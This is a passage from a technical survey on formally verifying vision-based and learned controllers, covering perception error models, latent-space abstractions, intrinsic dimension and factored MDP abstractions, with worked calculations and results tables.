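| Convolutional | 10 | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| Convolutional | 5 | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |
| Transformer | 10 | 3,517 | 390 | 2,890 | 5,707 | 776 |

With 20 decisions per second, the one-step analysis could not prove even a nearly stationary car safe from 60 metres away. A car in the slowest speed cell moves at most 1.5 centimetres between decisions, but each distance cell is 60 centimetres long, so the abstract car can move forward one cell at a time until it crashes. When the car makes fewer decisions per second, it moves further between them, and rounding its position to whole cells matters less. This lets the engineer prove more about the controller,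 but makes the controller slightly worse.

The proof covers far less variety in the images than the image size suggests. The braking generator's published architecture draws four latent variables from a standard normal distribution, but the verification restricts each one to between −0.01 and 0.01. All four would fall in that range in only about one in 250 million random draws. For a given distance, the verified images are therefore probably almost identical.

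At ten decisions per second, the three-step analysis took 374 GPU-hours for the convolutional controller and 3,609 for the transformer. Cai and colleagues warn that the time could grow exponentially with more than two state variables. If a third variable also had 100 intervals and each cell took as long as before, analyzing the convolutional controller would take more than four years on one GPU.

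Another way to replace the camera is to compute images from geometry. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) construct a mapping from states to images whose output a verifier can bound, and prove that the resulting reachable sets are sound. If the geometry is right, this removes the doubt about what a trained generator has missed. Katz and colleagues had avoided exact geometric models because they often don't exist for complicated real scenes.

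### Replacing perception with a table of its errors

A model can also leave out the camera and the perception network entirely. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway. TaxiNet has 24 layers and takes colour pictures of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers each. The model that replaces it has five positions and three headings, so the aircraft has 15 states apart from the error states.

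Păsăreanu and colleagues ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled pictures and counted how often it reported each position and heading for each true one. For example, 7,035 pictures showed the aircraft pointing straight ahead. TaxiNet reported 4,748 of these correctly, 2,139 as pointing left and 148 as pointing right. Their model therefore uses probabilities of 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021 for these three outcomes.

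These probabilities, combined with simple rules for the controller and the aircraft's motion, give a Markov chain, which is an MDP with no choice of actions. Suppose the aircraft is at the far left of the taxiway and pointing straight ahead. The network reports that the aircraft is in the centre with probability 0.382, and that it points to the right with probability 0.021. If both happen, the controller steers left and the aircraft leaves the taxiway, so the chance of an accident at this step is 0.382 × 0.021, or about 0.8%. The model checker PRISM adds up such chances over all paths, and answered a 30-step query in less than a tenth of a second.

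The sizes of the picture and the network do not affect this calculation. Its accuracy depends on the table and on the assumption that the test pictures are independent samples from the conditions the aircraft will meet. The Markov chain also draws the error at each step independently of the last, so the chance of misreading a straight heading five times in a row is 0.325⁵, or 0.4%. If the errors come from a low sun that stays in view for all five pictures, the chance could be close to 32.5%.

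*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) partly addresses this by making a separate table for each environmental condition. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds its model from pairs of true and estimated trajectories and tests whether the guarantees still hold in a deployment environment.

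The finite number of pictures adds further uncertainty. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to compute confidence intervals for the probability of an accident, but it could not compute them beyond a horizon of four within two hours. They also left out errors that never appeared in the data. For instance, TaxiNet mistook none of 2,101 left-pointing pictures for right-pointing ones, but this only shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate of this error is below about 0.14%.

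Engineers can test a safeguard before they build it. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a check that rejects a picture when the network's internal activity suggests a mistake, and the system then takes a new one. About 82% of the pictures passed, heading accuracy on those rose from 70% to 76%, and the computed probability of an accident fell.

### Bounding the error that safety allows

In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) worked backwards from the safety requirement to find how much error it allows in the perception network. Their main example is an electric car that keeps to its lane using LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings in 512 by 256 pixel colour images. The controller needs the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane from each image.

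The researchers divided the relevant distances and angles into 40, 80 or 160 regions. For each region they collected at least 300 simulated images and fitted a linear formula for the network's typical reading, which captures any consistent bias. An optimiser then found the reading closest to the typical one that would make the controller increase the car's tracking error, a measure of how far the car is from following the lane. The permitted readings form a circle around the typical reading, just small enough to exclude the one the optimiser found. CBMC, a bounded model checker for C programs, confirmed that the controller's code keeps the error from growing as long as every reading stays inside its circle.

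The proof is therefore conditional, and only sampling shows how often the real network meets the condition. In several of the 160 regions, more than 90% of sampled readings fell inside the circle. In others almost none did, especially near the lane centre, where the tracking error is nearly zero and even a tiny misreading can increase it. This matters little for safety, because a car near the lane centre is in no danger. The same pattern appeared for a farm robot that drives between crop rows, with 25 to 400 regions.

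Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating the matching share as a probability of safety, because they sampled states and conditions uniformly rather than by how often they occur on real roads. Even a 90% match leaves one reading in ten outside the proof. But the method can handle much larger images than the image generators can, and engineers can use it to find the situations in which the perception network needs to improve.

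### Atari games

Atari games are a common test for agents that learn from pixels. The screen has 210 by 160 pixels, and the console's 128 bytes of memory can take 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, different values. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) still checked agents exhaustively, because the games and trained agents were deterministic and only the agent's waiting time before its first move could vary. There were 30 possible waiting times, so 30 runs covered every case.

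Seven agents were each tested on 43 safety properties, such as not letting the gun overheat in the game *Assault*. The agents satisfied the property in 72 of the 301 tests, and 24 of the properties were violated by all seven agents. These results would be much harder to obtain with more randomness. For example, if the console could randomly repeat the agent's previous action in any frame, 20 frames would allow about a million different runs.

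Giacobbe and colleagues also built a shield, a program that blocks dangerous actions. Before each move, it runs the game's emulator five steps ahead and rules out any action that has no safe continuation. With 18 actions, there are up to 1.9 million sequences of five steps and 3.6 × 10¹² sequences of ten steps. The shield usually avoids checking every sequence by trying the agent's preferred actions first.

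The two shielded agents then satisfied every property whose violations an agent can avoid within the last ten frames. Shielding could not prevent a bowling ball from missing all the pins, because the ball is thrown hundreds of frames earlier and looking that far ahead is infeasible. One of the agents still violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run.

None of this verifies a learned world model, because the shield looks ahead using the emulator, which computes the game exactly. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) replaces the emulator with DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, and looks ahead using futures that this world model generates. It gives statistical bounds on the probability of correctly predicting a violation, but does not search every future that the model allows.

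A finite model can also be extracted from the agent instead of the game. A recurrent policy stores information about past images in a vector of continuous numbers. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, compress this memory and the features of each image into short discrete codes. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) explains that each unit of a code can only be −1, 0 or 1, and that further training can repair some of the performance lost in the compression. Recording which memory code follows each combination of memory code and image code turns the policy into a finite-state machine.

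Koul and colleagues did this for six Atari games and found that 3 memory states and 10 observations were enough for a perfect policy in *Pong*. A table with 30 entries can describe such a machine completely, but the machine represents only how the player reacts to what it sees. It doesn't specify which picture follows each action, and a model checker would need that information to determine whether the player can lose.

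### Safety analysis inside a learned world model

A world model trained on images does predict what follows each action, although in its latent space rather than in pixels. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy use such a model to decide which latent states are safe. They apply Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which gives each state a value equal to the smallest safety margin that the best possible controller will encounter from there on. In its basic form, the value satisfies

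*V*(*z*) = min{ℓ(*z*), maxₐ *V*(*f*(*z*, *a*))},

where *z* is the latent state, ℓ(*z*) is the current margin and is negative in an accident, and *f* is the world model's prediction after action *a*. If *V*(*z*) is negative, no sequence of actions can avoid an accident in the model.

A program can solve this equation numerically on a grid when there are only a few measured variables. The latent space is too large for a grid, so Nakamura and colleagues estimate *V* by reinforcement learning on runs generated by the world model. The resulting safety filter can replace a dangerous action with the one that has the highest estimated value.

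They compared the filter with a grid solution on a simple car that has to avoid an obstacle, an example they chose because a grid can solve it. A latent space would help most in tasks where the unsafe states are hard to write down in measured variables, but those tasks may have no such reference solution.

The filter has no proof for two reasons. Reinforcement learning doesn't bound the error in *V* for latent states that the imagined runs never visited, so an unsafe state could have a positive value. Even an exact solution would be exact only for the world model, whose predictions may differ from what the camera later shows.

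No work described in this section builds a sound finite abstraction of a world model trained on pixels. Such an abstraction would have to enclose every latent state that can follow each cell. The image generators of Katz and colleagues and of Cai and colleagues avoid this difficulty because they only draw the current scene, while known two-variable equations determine the next state. The LiDAR readings in a 26-variable result are measured distances, not images.

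## Does low intrinsic dimension make state explosion a smaller problem than it looks?

The robot in the 26-variable result moves in a plane among fixed obstacles. Its position determines all 26 variables, which are 24 LiDAR readings and two numbers that give the direction to its goal. The system's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent coordinates needed to describe the states it visits, is therefore two. At ten cells per axis, a grid over all 26 variables would have 10²⁶ cells, while a grid over the robot's position would have 100.

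The optimistic argument is that many systems resemble this robot. If a system has *n* measured variables but its states stay on a surface of lower dimension *d*, an abstraction should need about *k*ᵈ cells instead of *k*ⁿ. The rate-distortion bound doesn't rule this out, because it assumes the states fill the whole *n*-dimensional space.

Low intrinsic dimension does reduce the number of cells, and one method has used it to prove properties that could not be proved with a grid over the measured variables. But the systems in those proofs had only two or three independent coordinates. Compressing a system below its intrinsic dimension makes its next state ambiguous. Estimates of that dimension come from typical data, which may contain few accidents.

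### Counting the coordinates in a video

A 128-by-128-pixel colour image of a pendulum contains 49,152 numbers, although the pendulum's angle and angular velocity fully describe its state. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried to recover such small sets of variables from video alone. Since one frame doesn't show velocity, their network takes two consecutive frames, compresses them into a latent vector and predicts the next two.

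They then applied the Levina–Bickel algorithm to the latent vectors. It estimates dimension from how quickly the number of neighbours around a point grows with distance. On a *d*-dimensional surface, doubling the radius multiplies the number of neighbours by about 2ᵈ, so a factor of 4 indicates two dimensions and a factor of 16 indicates four.

The estimates matched the known physics, with four variables for a rigid double pendulum and six for an elastic one. Nobody knows the true number for systems such as a flame or a lava lamp, and Chen and colleagues could say only that the ranking looked reasonable. They also rounded to the nearest even number, because positions and velocities come in pairs. A reported 4 can therefore mean any estimate between 3 and 5, and a grid with ten cells per axis has a hundred times as many cells in five dimensions as in three. A later paper, *Automated Discovery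 of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024), rounds to the nearest whole number and repeats the estimate with latent vectors of length 64 and 8,192.

Finding the coordinates is harder than finding how many are needed. When Chen and colleagues shrank the network's latent vector directly to the intrinsic dimension, its predictions failed, so they trained a second network to compress the longer vectors. A small network could recover the pendulum's angle from the resulting two variables with an error of about 6 degrees, compared with 20 to 63 degrees from two variables chosen by principal component analysis, the standard linear method. *Data-driven discovery of intrinsic dynamics* (Floryan, 2021) also used neural networks to reduce several high-dimensional systems to the dimension of the curved surface on which their data lie.

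Predictions made with the compressed variables stayed realistic for longer than those made with the larger vectors, but single-step predictions were less accurate. That may be a good trade-off for forecasting, but a safety proof needs an upper bound on the error, which neither kind of prediction provides.

### Why compression can make the next state ambiguous

Reed and colleagues illustrate the problem with a system of two variables, *x* and *y*. At each step, *x* becomes *x* + *y*, and *y* becomes 0.1*x* − *y*. Suppose the encoder keeps only the sum *z* = *x* + *y*. The next sum is

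*z*′ = (*x* + *y*) + (0.1*x* − *y*) = 1.1*x*,

which depends on *x*, a value that the encoder has discarded. The states (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both have *z* = 0, but the next value of *z* is 1.1 for the first and −1.1 for the second. If *x* and *y* can each lie anywhere between −1 and 1, then *z* = 0 can lead to any value from −1.1 to 1.1, which is more than half of the range of *z* itself.

A finer grid doesn't remove this ambiguity, because even an exact value of *z* has many successors. The cell around zero has more than 20 successors when cells are 0.1 wide and more than 200 when they are 0.01 wide.

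An ordinary latent model hides the ambiguity by predicting a single next value. If training minimises the squared error, the model learns the average of the possible successors. When *x* and *y* are independent and uniformly distributed, the average *x* for a given *z* is *z*/2, so the model predicts *z*′ = 0.55*z* and every run of the model settles at zero. In the real system, two steps multiply both variables by 1.1, so every run that doesn't start at zero grows without limit. An engineer could therefore correctly prove that the latent model is stable even though the real system is unstable.

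### Building a sound abstraction in the latent space

Reed and colleagues therefore let each latent state have a set of successors. Their method uses recorded transitions of an unknown deterministic system to check whether the system reaches a goal without entering an unsafe region or leaving its domain.

The encoder is a neural network whose layers are restricted so that it is a convex function and all states with the same code form one connected set. An ordinary ReLU network can give separate regions the same codes. Reed and colleagues construct one whose output rises near (−2, −2) and near (2, 2) and is zero elsewhere. When they trained the restricted encoder and left out either of two terms that regularise the latent space, the latent space often collapsed to a line or a point, which makes an abstraction impossible.

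The method then draws the goal and the unsafe regions in the latent space. For each unsafe region, it samples points, encodes them, takes the smallest convex shape that contains the results and widens it by a margin. For the goal, it instead removes every latent point that a state outside the goal might also map to. The stated confidence of at least 99.99% refers to the risk that a sampling error could misplace a region.

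To model the ambiguous dynamics, the method adds a hidden coordinate *c* that selects one successor from the set. In the example with *z* = *x* + *y*, *c* could simply be *x*, which gives *z*′ = 1.1*c*. In general a network learns a suitable *c* from the data. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a function from samples together with an uncertainty, then predicts *z*′ from *z* and *c*. The method takes the lowest and highest predictions over all values of *c* and widens this range by

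*σ* √(*B*² − *d*\*),

where *σ* is the predicted uncertainty, *B* limits how irregular the unknown function can be, and *d*\* is a correction that can safely be set to zero.

The method then builds a grid over the latent space, as for the cart, and uses the widened ranges as output boxes. The model checker labels each cell "yes", "no" or "unknown". If a cell is labelled "yes", every original state that the encoder maps into it satisfies the specification, with the stated confidence. Because the encoder is convex, finding original states for a given cell is a convex optimisation problem, which a computer can solve efficiently.

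The result could be wrong in ways the 99.99% doesn't cover, because the proof also assumes that *B* is large enough and that the true function is almost exactly one of the very smooth functions the Gaussian process can represent. Reed and colleagues call the smoothness assumption standard, but the data can't confirm it.

Their formula for the sampling margin also appears too small when the samples fill a high-dimensional region. For example, an encoder that keeps two coordinates maps a 26-dimensional ball of radius 1 onto a disc of radius 1. Among 500,000 points drawn uniformly from the ball, the farthest typically lands only about 0.8 from the disc's centre, because most of the ball's volume projects towards the middle. The formula gives a margin of about 0.0002, which leaves the outer part of the disc uncovered. The robot experiment may avoid this problem, because Reed and colleagues use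 known relations between the variables to sample only physically possible combinations, which vary with just two coordinates.

### How much was there to compress?

The table shows averages over five trials. The last column gives the share of the latent space's area that received a "yes", which can differ from the share of the original states that did.

| System | Measured variables | Independent coordinates | Latent variables | Time to build the abstraction | Proved |
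|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking rotation | 3 | 3 | 2 | 495 s | 99.999% |
| Same, with redundant measurements | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1,817 s | 100% |
| Same, with an obstacle | 6 | 3 | 2 | 4,227 s | 47% |
| Robot with LiDAR | 26 | 2 | 2 | 6,239 s | 48% |

The robot example gives the largest reduction in measured variables, but it is the easiest test of the argument because the robot's position has only two coordinates. Reed and colleagues note that the latent space looks like a flipped and rescaled version of the robot's surroundings. An engineer who knew the map could have put a grid on the floor plan and computed the LiDAR readings from it, so the abstraction should be compared with a two-dimensional grid rather than one with 10²⁶ cells. The encoder is useful when nobody knows which two coordinates to choose. But it is tied to one arrangement of obstacles and one goal, and moving either would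 probably require a new encoder and a new abstraction.

In the run that Reed and colleagues describe in detail, building the first abstraction for the robot took 681 seconds, and ten rounds of refinement took another two hours. Most of that time went into bounding the Gaussian process, while model checking took less than a second per round. At this size, the bottleneck is enclosing the learned dynamics over each cell, not the number of states. Verification still did not return "yes" for more than half of the latent space.

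Reducing three variables to two is a harder test of compression, because all three affect the motion and the encoder has to discard something. The latent abstraction still succeeded, while a grid built from data over the original three variables failed. Because of uncertainty in the slow-moving variables, some of that grid's cells had transitions back to themselves, so the checker could not rule out that the system stays in them forever. A three-dimensional grid built from the true equations proved the property from every state.

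But the dynamics in this test are gentle. Each step rotates two of the variables and shrinks all three by 30%. There is no obstacle, and the goal is a box around the origin. A short calculation shows that every allowed starting state reaches the goal within six steps. The shrinking also limits the damage from ambiguity, because all states that share a code move towards the same place.

The effect of losing a coordinate becomes clear when an obstacle is added. The six-variable system adds three measurements that follow from the third variable, so it still has three independent coordinates. The method proved the property for the whole latent space without an obstacle, but for less than half of it with one. With the obstacle, the time to build the abstraction also varied so much between trials that its reported spread was as large as its average.

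The "no" cells in this test are even less informative. Formally, "no" means the abstract system can never satisfy the specification from that cell. When Reed and colleagues started runs of the real system there, only about 40% hit the obstacle, and the rest reached the goal safely. The obstacle is a block that fills a quarter of the third variable's range, and an encoder that dropped this variable would turn the block into a column four times as large. The learned encoder is more complicated, but its latent obstacle also covers safe states. A "no" from this method should therefore be treated as another "unknown", although a "yes" can support a safety claim.

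The alternative, a coarse grid over the six measured variables, did worse, however. It had more cells than the latent abstraction, ran for 3,064 seconds, and proved the goal reachable only from states already in it.

### What raises the dimension

These systems are deterministic, as the usual definition of intrinsic dimension requires. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024), which also estimates dimensions from data, explicitly assumes that a finite set of variables exists, corresponds one-to-one with the observations, and evolves deterministically.

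Sensor noise breaks the one-to-one correspondence. If each of the robot's 24 LiDAR readings has its own independent error of a centimetre, the measurements no longer lie on a two-dimensional surface but fill a thin layer around it with at least 24 dimensions. The layer looks two-dimensional at the scale of a metre but not at the scale of a few millimetres. An encoder can often average the errors away, but the controller reacts to the noisy readings, so the robot's next position depends on errors that the latent state may not record. Reed and colleagues leave noise as an open question.

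Discontinuities make abstraction harder without changing the dimension. When the robot moves past the corner of an obstacle, a reading can jump from one metre to five. The possible measurements still form a two-dimensional surface, but the jumps break it into pieces, and the dimension does not determine how many. Reed and colleagues cover each jump by including every value in between. This keeps the abstraction sound but adds successors that the robot cannot reach, and the boundaries of the unproved regions match places where the dynamics jump. A walking robot would have similar jumps in its velocities when its feet strike the ground.

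The intrinsic dimension itself is high when there are many independent objects. Ten cars, each with a position and a velocity in the plane, have 40 independent coordinates, and compression can't reduce that number without discarding information about some of the cars.

Rare events may be the most serious problem for safety, because an estimate can miss them entirely. The Levina–Bickel estimate is an average of local estimates. Suppose 99.9% of the recorded frames show ordinary driving with two independent coordinates, and 0.1% show a skid with six. Even if the algorithm estimates both correctly, the average is 2.004. An encoder with two latent variables would then reproduce nearly all of the data well but could not represent the four additional coordinates of a skid. Collecting more ordinary driving data would make the estimate more precise without correcting this.

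### Other ways to use a latent space

A fixed controller can also lower the dimension by forcing a complicated body to move in a simple way. For example, engineers often treat a walking robot as an inverted pendulum. In *MORALS*, Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2023) used this idea to analyse a simulated humanoid with 67 state variables and a three-fingered robot hand with 96. They wanted to find the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the controller eventually brings the system to a particular resting state or repeating motion.

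They encoded the humanoid's states into two latent variables, divided the resulting two-dimensional space into cells, and computed where a learned model of the latent dynamics sends each cell's corners. Grouping cells that can all reach one another gives a Morse graph, a small diagram showing where runs settle and which groups lead to which. The humanoid's graph has one end point for the desired behaviour and one for failure, with an undecided region between them.

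These are the largest systems in this section, but the result is an estimate rather than a proof. Training minimises the average error on recorded runs, the latent model gives one successor per state, and the analysis keeps only cells that contain an encoded sample or lie next to one that does. The method could therefore fail in the same way as the averaged model of *z* = *x* + *y*. Vieira and colleagues report promising accuracy from relatively little data, which makes the method useful for deciding where to test a robot. A safety claim would need a bound on the difference between the latent model and the robot.

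Classical model order reduction replaces a system of equations with a smaller one that behaves nearly the same, but its theory is most developed for linear systems with known equations. According to *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025), engineers usually construct reduced models of nonlinear systems case by case, and the classical techniques don't carry over when the system is more complex or no accurate model exists.

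Lutkus and colleagues give conditions under which a guarantee transfers from any latent model, learned or designed by hand, to the original system. In discrete time, one of their conditions compares two routes to the next latent state. The first lets the real system take a step and then encodes the result. The second encodes the current state and then applies the latent model. The largest difference between the two must satisfy

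sup ‖*E*(*f*(*x*)) − *f*_z(*E*(*x*))‖ ≤ *γ*,

where *E* is the encoder, *f* and *f*_z are the real and latent dynamics under the controller, and the supremum covers every state *x* in the domain.

They combine conditions of this kind with a Lyapunov function *V*, a quantity like energy that falls along every run of the latent model. In continuous time, if *V* falls at a rate of at least *ρV* in the latent model, then in the real system it satisfies

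d*V*/d*t* ≤ −*ρV* + *Lγ*,

where *L* limits how steeply *V* can change. *V* therefore keeps falling until it reaches about *Lγ*/*ρ*. With *L* = 2, *ρ* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.05, that level is 0.2, and a model ten times less accurate would raise it to 2. They prove a similar result for barrier functions, which show that a system never leaves a safe set, and apply the theory to balancing a pole on a cart and keeping two vehicles from colliding.

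A small *V* constrains only what the encoder records. If the encoder keeps only the sum of two variables, the state (1000, −1000) has the same code as the origin, so a proof that the sum settles near zero doesn't show that either variable stays small. Lutkus and colleagues therefore require every original state whose code lies in the latent safe set to be safe.

For the averaged model of *z* = *x* + *y*, *γ* is 1.1 when *x* and *y* range from −1 to 1. That is as large as the biggest value the model predicts, so the condition exposes the false stability proof. But finding *γ* requires an upper limit on the error over all the original variables, and the largest error in a set of samples gives only a lower limit. The latent space makes it easier to find and check *V*, but checking the latent model remains a high-dimensional problem.

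## Do objects and factored latent variables keep abstractions small?

Compression can't reduce the 40 coordinates of ten independently moving cars, but each car reacts mostly to the few cars near it. A factored model uses this by representing the state as a list of variables, where the next value of each depends on only a few others.

Factoring makes a model much shorter to write down, and one form of it has cut the memory needed for a sound abstraction by a factor of 30,000. Factoring does not reduce the number of joint states, however, and the largest abstraction in that work has seven variables. Neural networks can learn to split a scene into objects, but they don't provide the guarantee that a sound abstraction would need.

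### Ten objects and ten million distributions

Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, use the example of a ring of computers that each either work or have failed. A working computer keeps working with probability 0.95 if the computer before it in the ring works, and 0.475 if that one has failed. A failed computer recovers with probability 0.0475 or 0.0238. When nobody reboots anything, these four numbers describe the whole ring, because the probability of a joint transition is a product with one factor per computer:

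*P*(*x*′ | *x*) = ∏ᵢ *P*(*x*ᵢ′ | *x*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ₋₁).

A model of thirty computers that uses four numbers for each needs 120 numbers, while an ordinary table over their billion joint states would need about 10¹⁸. A dynamic Bayesian network is a diagram of which current variables affect which next ones. The parents of *x*ᵢ′ are the current variables that affect it.

If ten objects can each occupy any of 100 cells, they have 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ joint states, and a full transition table would have 10⁴⁰ entries. If each object's next cell depends only on its own cell and those of two fixed neighbours, those three cells have 100³ = 10⁶ combinations, so each object needs 10⁶ conditional distributions and all ten need 10⁷. Each distribution lists 100 probabilities, so the full set is a billion numbers, which fit in 8 gigabytes.

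The assumption of fixed neighbours suits computers in a ring better than cars. If any two objects can collide, every object is a parent of every other, and the number of distributions rises to 10²¹. Guestrin and colleagues also exploit context-specific structure, in which the current situation determines which dependencies matter. In their example, a factory cell may receive parts from any other cell, but only from cells with a lathe when the order is for a cylindrical part. Similarly, two cars may affect each other only while they are close.

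### Why a short description can still be hard to verify

Suppose the ten objects start in independent random positions. After one step, each object's position depends on three starting positions, after two steps on five, and after three on seven. By then, even objects on opposite sides of the ring depend on some of the same starting positions, so all ten can be correlated. *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 2013) gives a similar example, in which a few links are enough to correlate all the variables by the third time step. Once all the variables are correlated, the exact joint distribution is no longer a product of smaller distributions.

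A model checker that works backwards from accidents needs tables that grow in the same way. The chance that the first object has an accident in the next step depends on three objects, so a table of it has 10⁶ entries. Looking two steps ahead takes 10¹⁰ entries, three steps 10¹⁴, and five steps the full 10²⁰. *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (2013) warns against expecting factored dynamics and rewards to produce a structured value function.

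Littman proved in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning* that deciding whether a compactly described system has a plan that reaches its goal with sufficient probability is EXPTIME-complete. The problem is at least as hard as any that a computer can solve in exponential time, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. Unlike the earlier hardness result for state explosion, this one needs no unproved assumption about P and PSPACE. If the plan may take only polynomially many steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it.

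Approximation can do much better on favourable problems. Guestrin and colleagues approximate the value function with a sum of functions that each involve only a few variables. They compress a linear program with exponentially many inequalities into an equivalent one of polynomial size. This let them plan in systems with more than 10⁴⁰ states, which is the number of joint states of 133 computers that can each be working or failed.

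These methods maximise rewards, but their linear program could in principle also give a sound safety bound. Any function that satisfies all the inequalities is at least as large as the true value, so if the reward counts accidents, the function gives an upper limit on their discounted probability. The limit will be too high to be useful if no sum of small functions comes close to the true value.

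Boyen and Koller instead approximate the distribution over states, replacing it after each step with a product of separate distributions. Randomness in the system gradually erases the resulting errors, because each step multiplies the divergence from the true distribution by at most 1 − *γ*, where *γ* measures how much the possible successors of any two states overlap. If each approximation adds at most *ε*, the total error stays below *ε*/*γ*. But *γ* is often zero in safety problems. For example, a crashed car stays crashed and a parked car stays parked, so the two states share no successor and the theorem gives no limit on the accumulated error.

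### Storing one variable at a time

Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti's *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* uses a modified kind of factoring that keeps the abstraction sound. If the noise is independent across variables, the probability of landing in a cell is the product of the probabilities of landing in that cell's interval along each axis. The abstraction therefore stores bounds on the probabilities for intervals instead of cells. With *k* intervals along each of *n* axes, this takes 2*nk*ⁿ⁺¹ numbers per action instead of 2*k*²ⁿ. For seven variables with eight intervals each, that is 235 million numbers instead of 8.8 trillion.

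The table shows some of their results for runs of ten steps. The last column gives the guaranteed probability of success, averaged over the starting cells.

| System | Variables | Cells | Memory | Memory for a plain interval MDP | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, learned Gaussian process | 3 | 25,600 | 352 MB | 14.3 GB | 0.362 |
| Cart-pole, neural network | 4 | 192,000 | 611 MB | 1.6 GB | 0.004 |
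| Linear system | 6 | 262,144 | 237 MB | 1.1 TB | 0.958 |
| Linear system | 7 | 2,097,152 | 2.3 GB | 70.4 TB | 0.952 |

The savings on the linear systems are large, but the terabyte figures are calculated, not measured, because the competing tool ran out of memory. These systems are also easy because they have no control inputs, and each variable shrinks towards zero and depends on only one other variable.

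The cart-pole model is the only one whose dynamics are a neural network, and its guarantees are too loose to be useful for most cells. At least one cell has a guaranteed probability above 0.4, but the average gap between the lower and upper bounds is 0.76, which leaves most cells "unknown". One likely reason is the coarse grid, whose velocity intervals are 3.4 units wide. Using structure did cut the time needed to build the abstraction from nearly 12 hours to 4 minutes.

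Keeping the variables separate can also tighten the bounds. Suppose two robots each turn left with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and have an accident if they turn the same way. Multiplying the intervals gives each of the four combinations a probability between 0.16 and 0.36. A plain interval MDP doesn't require the robots to act independently, so it allows an accident probability as high as 0.68. If they do act independently, the maximum is 0.52. Computing that maximum exactly is hard when there are many variables, so Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti optimise one variable at a time, which gives an upper bound of 0.60 here.

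The solver still has to visit every joint state, and its running time grows roughly with the square of the number of states. Adding the seventh variable increased the solving time from 6 minutes to almost 4 hours. If an eighth variable increased it by the same factor, solving would take about six days. At eight intervals per axis, the abstraction of the twelve-variable drone would have 69 billion cells, and storing the bounds for a single action would take about 100 terabytes.

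*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* builds a similar model from recorded transitions, without known equations. For a robot with four variables and 810,000 cells, it needed 3.4 gigabytes instead of 80 and guaranteed an 87% chance of reaching the goal. But this took 25,000 simulator samples for every cell-action pair, or 1.8 × 10¹¹ in total. A real robot taking one second per step would need about 5,800 years to collect them. With 1,000 samples per pair, the guarantee fell to 50%.

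Data alone also cannot guarantee that a system stays safe forever, because a finite sample never rules out a transition to an unsafe cell. Over an infinite run, even a tiny possible chance of that transition at each step reduces the guaranteed probability of staying safe to zero. An engineer can avoid this by supplying limits on how large the noise can be.

Neither method uses the sparse dependencies of the ten-object example. Both store separate bounds for every joint state, as if each variable depended on all the others, and save memory only on the successors. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions* leaves sparse dependencies to future work, though it notes that Soudjani, Abate and Majumdar had already used them in abstractions of known models. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) learns factored models with uncertain probabilities from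 fewer samples, but for systems that are already finite.

### When the noise is shared

Factored abstractions strictly require independent noise. Suppose a gust pushes two drones both left or both right, with probability ½ each. If the drones moved independently and each could go either way, they would sometimes go in different directions. So no pair of independent distributions reproduces the gust's effect, even if the abstraction allows every probability from 0 to 1 for each drone. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions* proves in general that if the true transition probabilities over the cells do not factor, no abstraction made of products of independent distributions can include them.

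Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti partly solve this problem by describing the noise as a mixture. One component pushes both drones left, the other pushes both right, and the noise is independent within each component. The solver then handles one factored model per component. This works well for a gust with two directions, but complicated correlations may need many components.

### Objects learned from images

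An engineer who models ten cars by hand knows which variables belong to which car, but a network that receives pixels has to find the cars first. In 2020, contrastive structured world models separated the objects in simple scenes, such as five blocks on a 5 by 5 grid. Those blocks have only 6.4 million arrangements, so a model checker could enumerate them if the latent variables reliably gave the blocks' positions.

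Many later models use Slot Attention, which divides an image's features among a fixed number of latent vectors called slots. The slots compete for parts of the image, and ideally each represents one object. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) traces later work through SAVi, which tracks slots through video; SlotFormer, which predicts how they will change; and DINOSAUR, which finds object-like components in real images. Recent work, including *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), uses object-centric models for planning. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) studies how slot quality affects prediction, planning and robustness.

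*Slot-JEPA* also notes that slots learned without supervision may not correspond to physical objects. If a scene has eight objects but the model has only seven slots, two objects may merge into one slot, and the abstraction then needs 100² = 10,000 values for that slot to record both positions. Two slots may also swap objects between frames, so a safety property about the car in slot 3 would then apply to a different car. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes a training method, Slot Contrast, that aligns slots over time and makes tracking more robust, but this training doesn't guarantee that swaps never happen.

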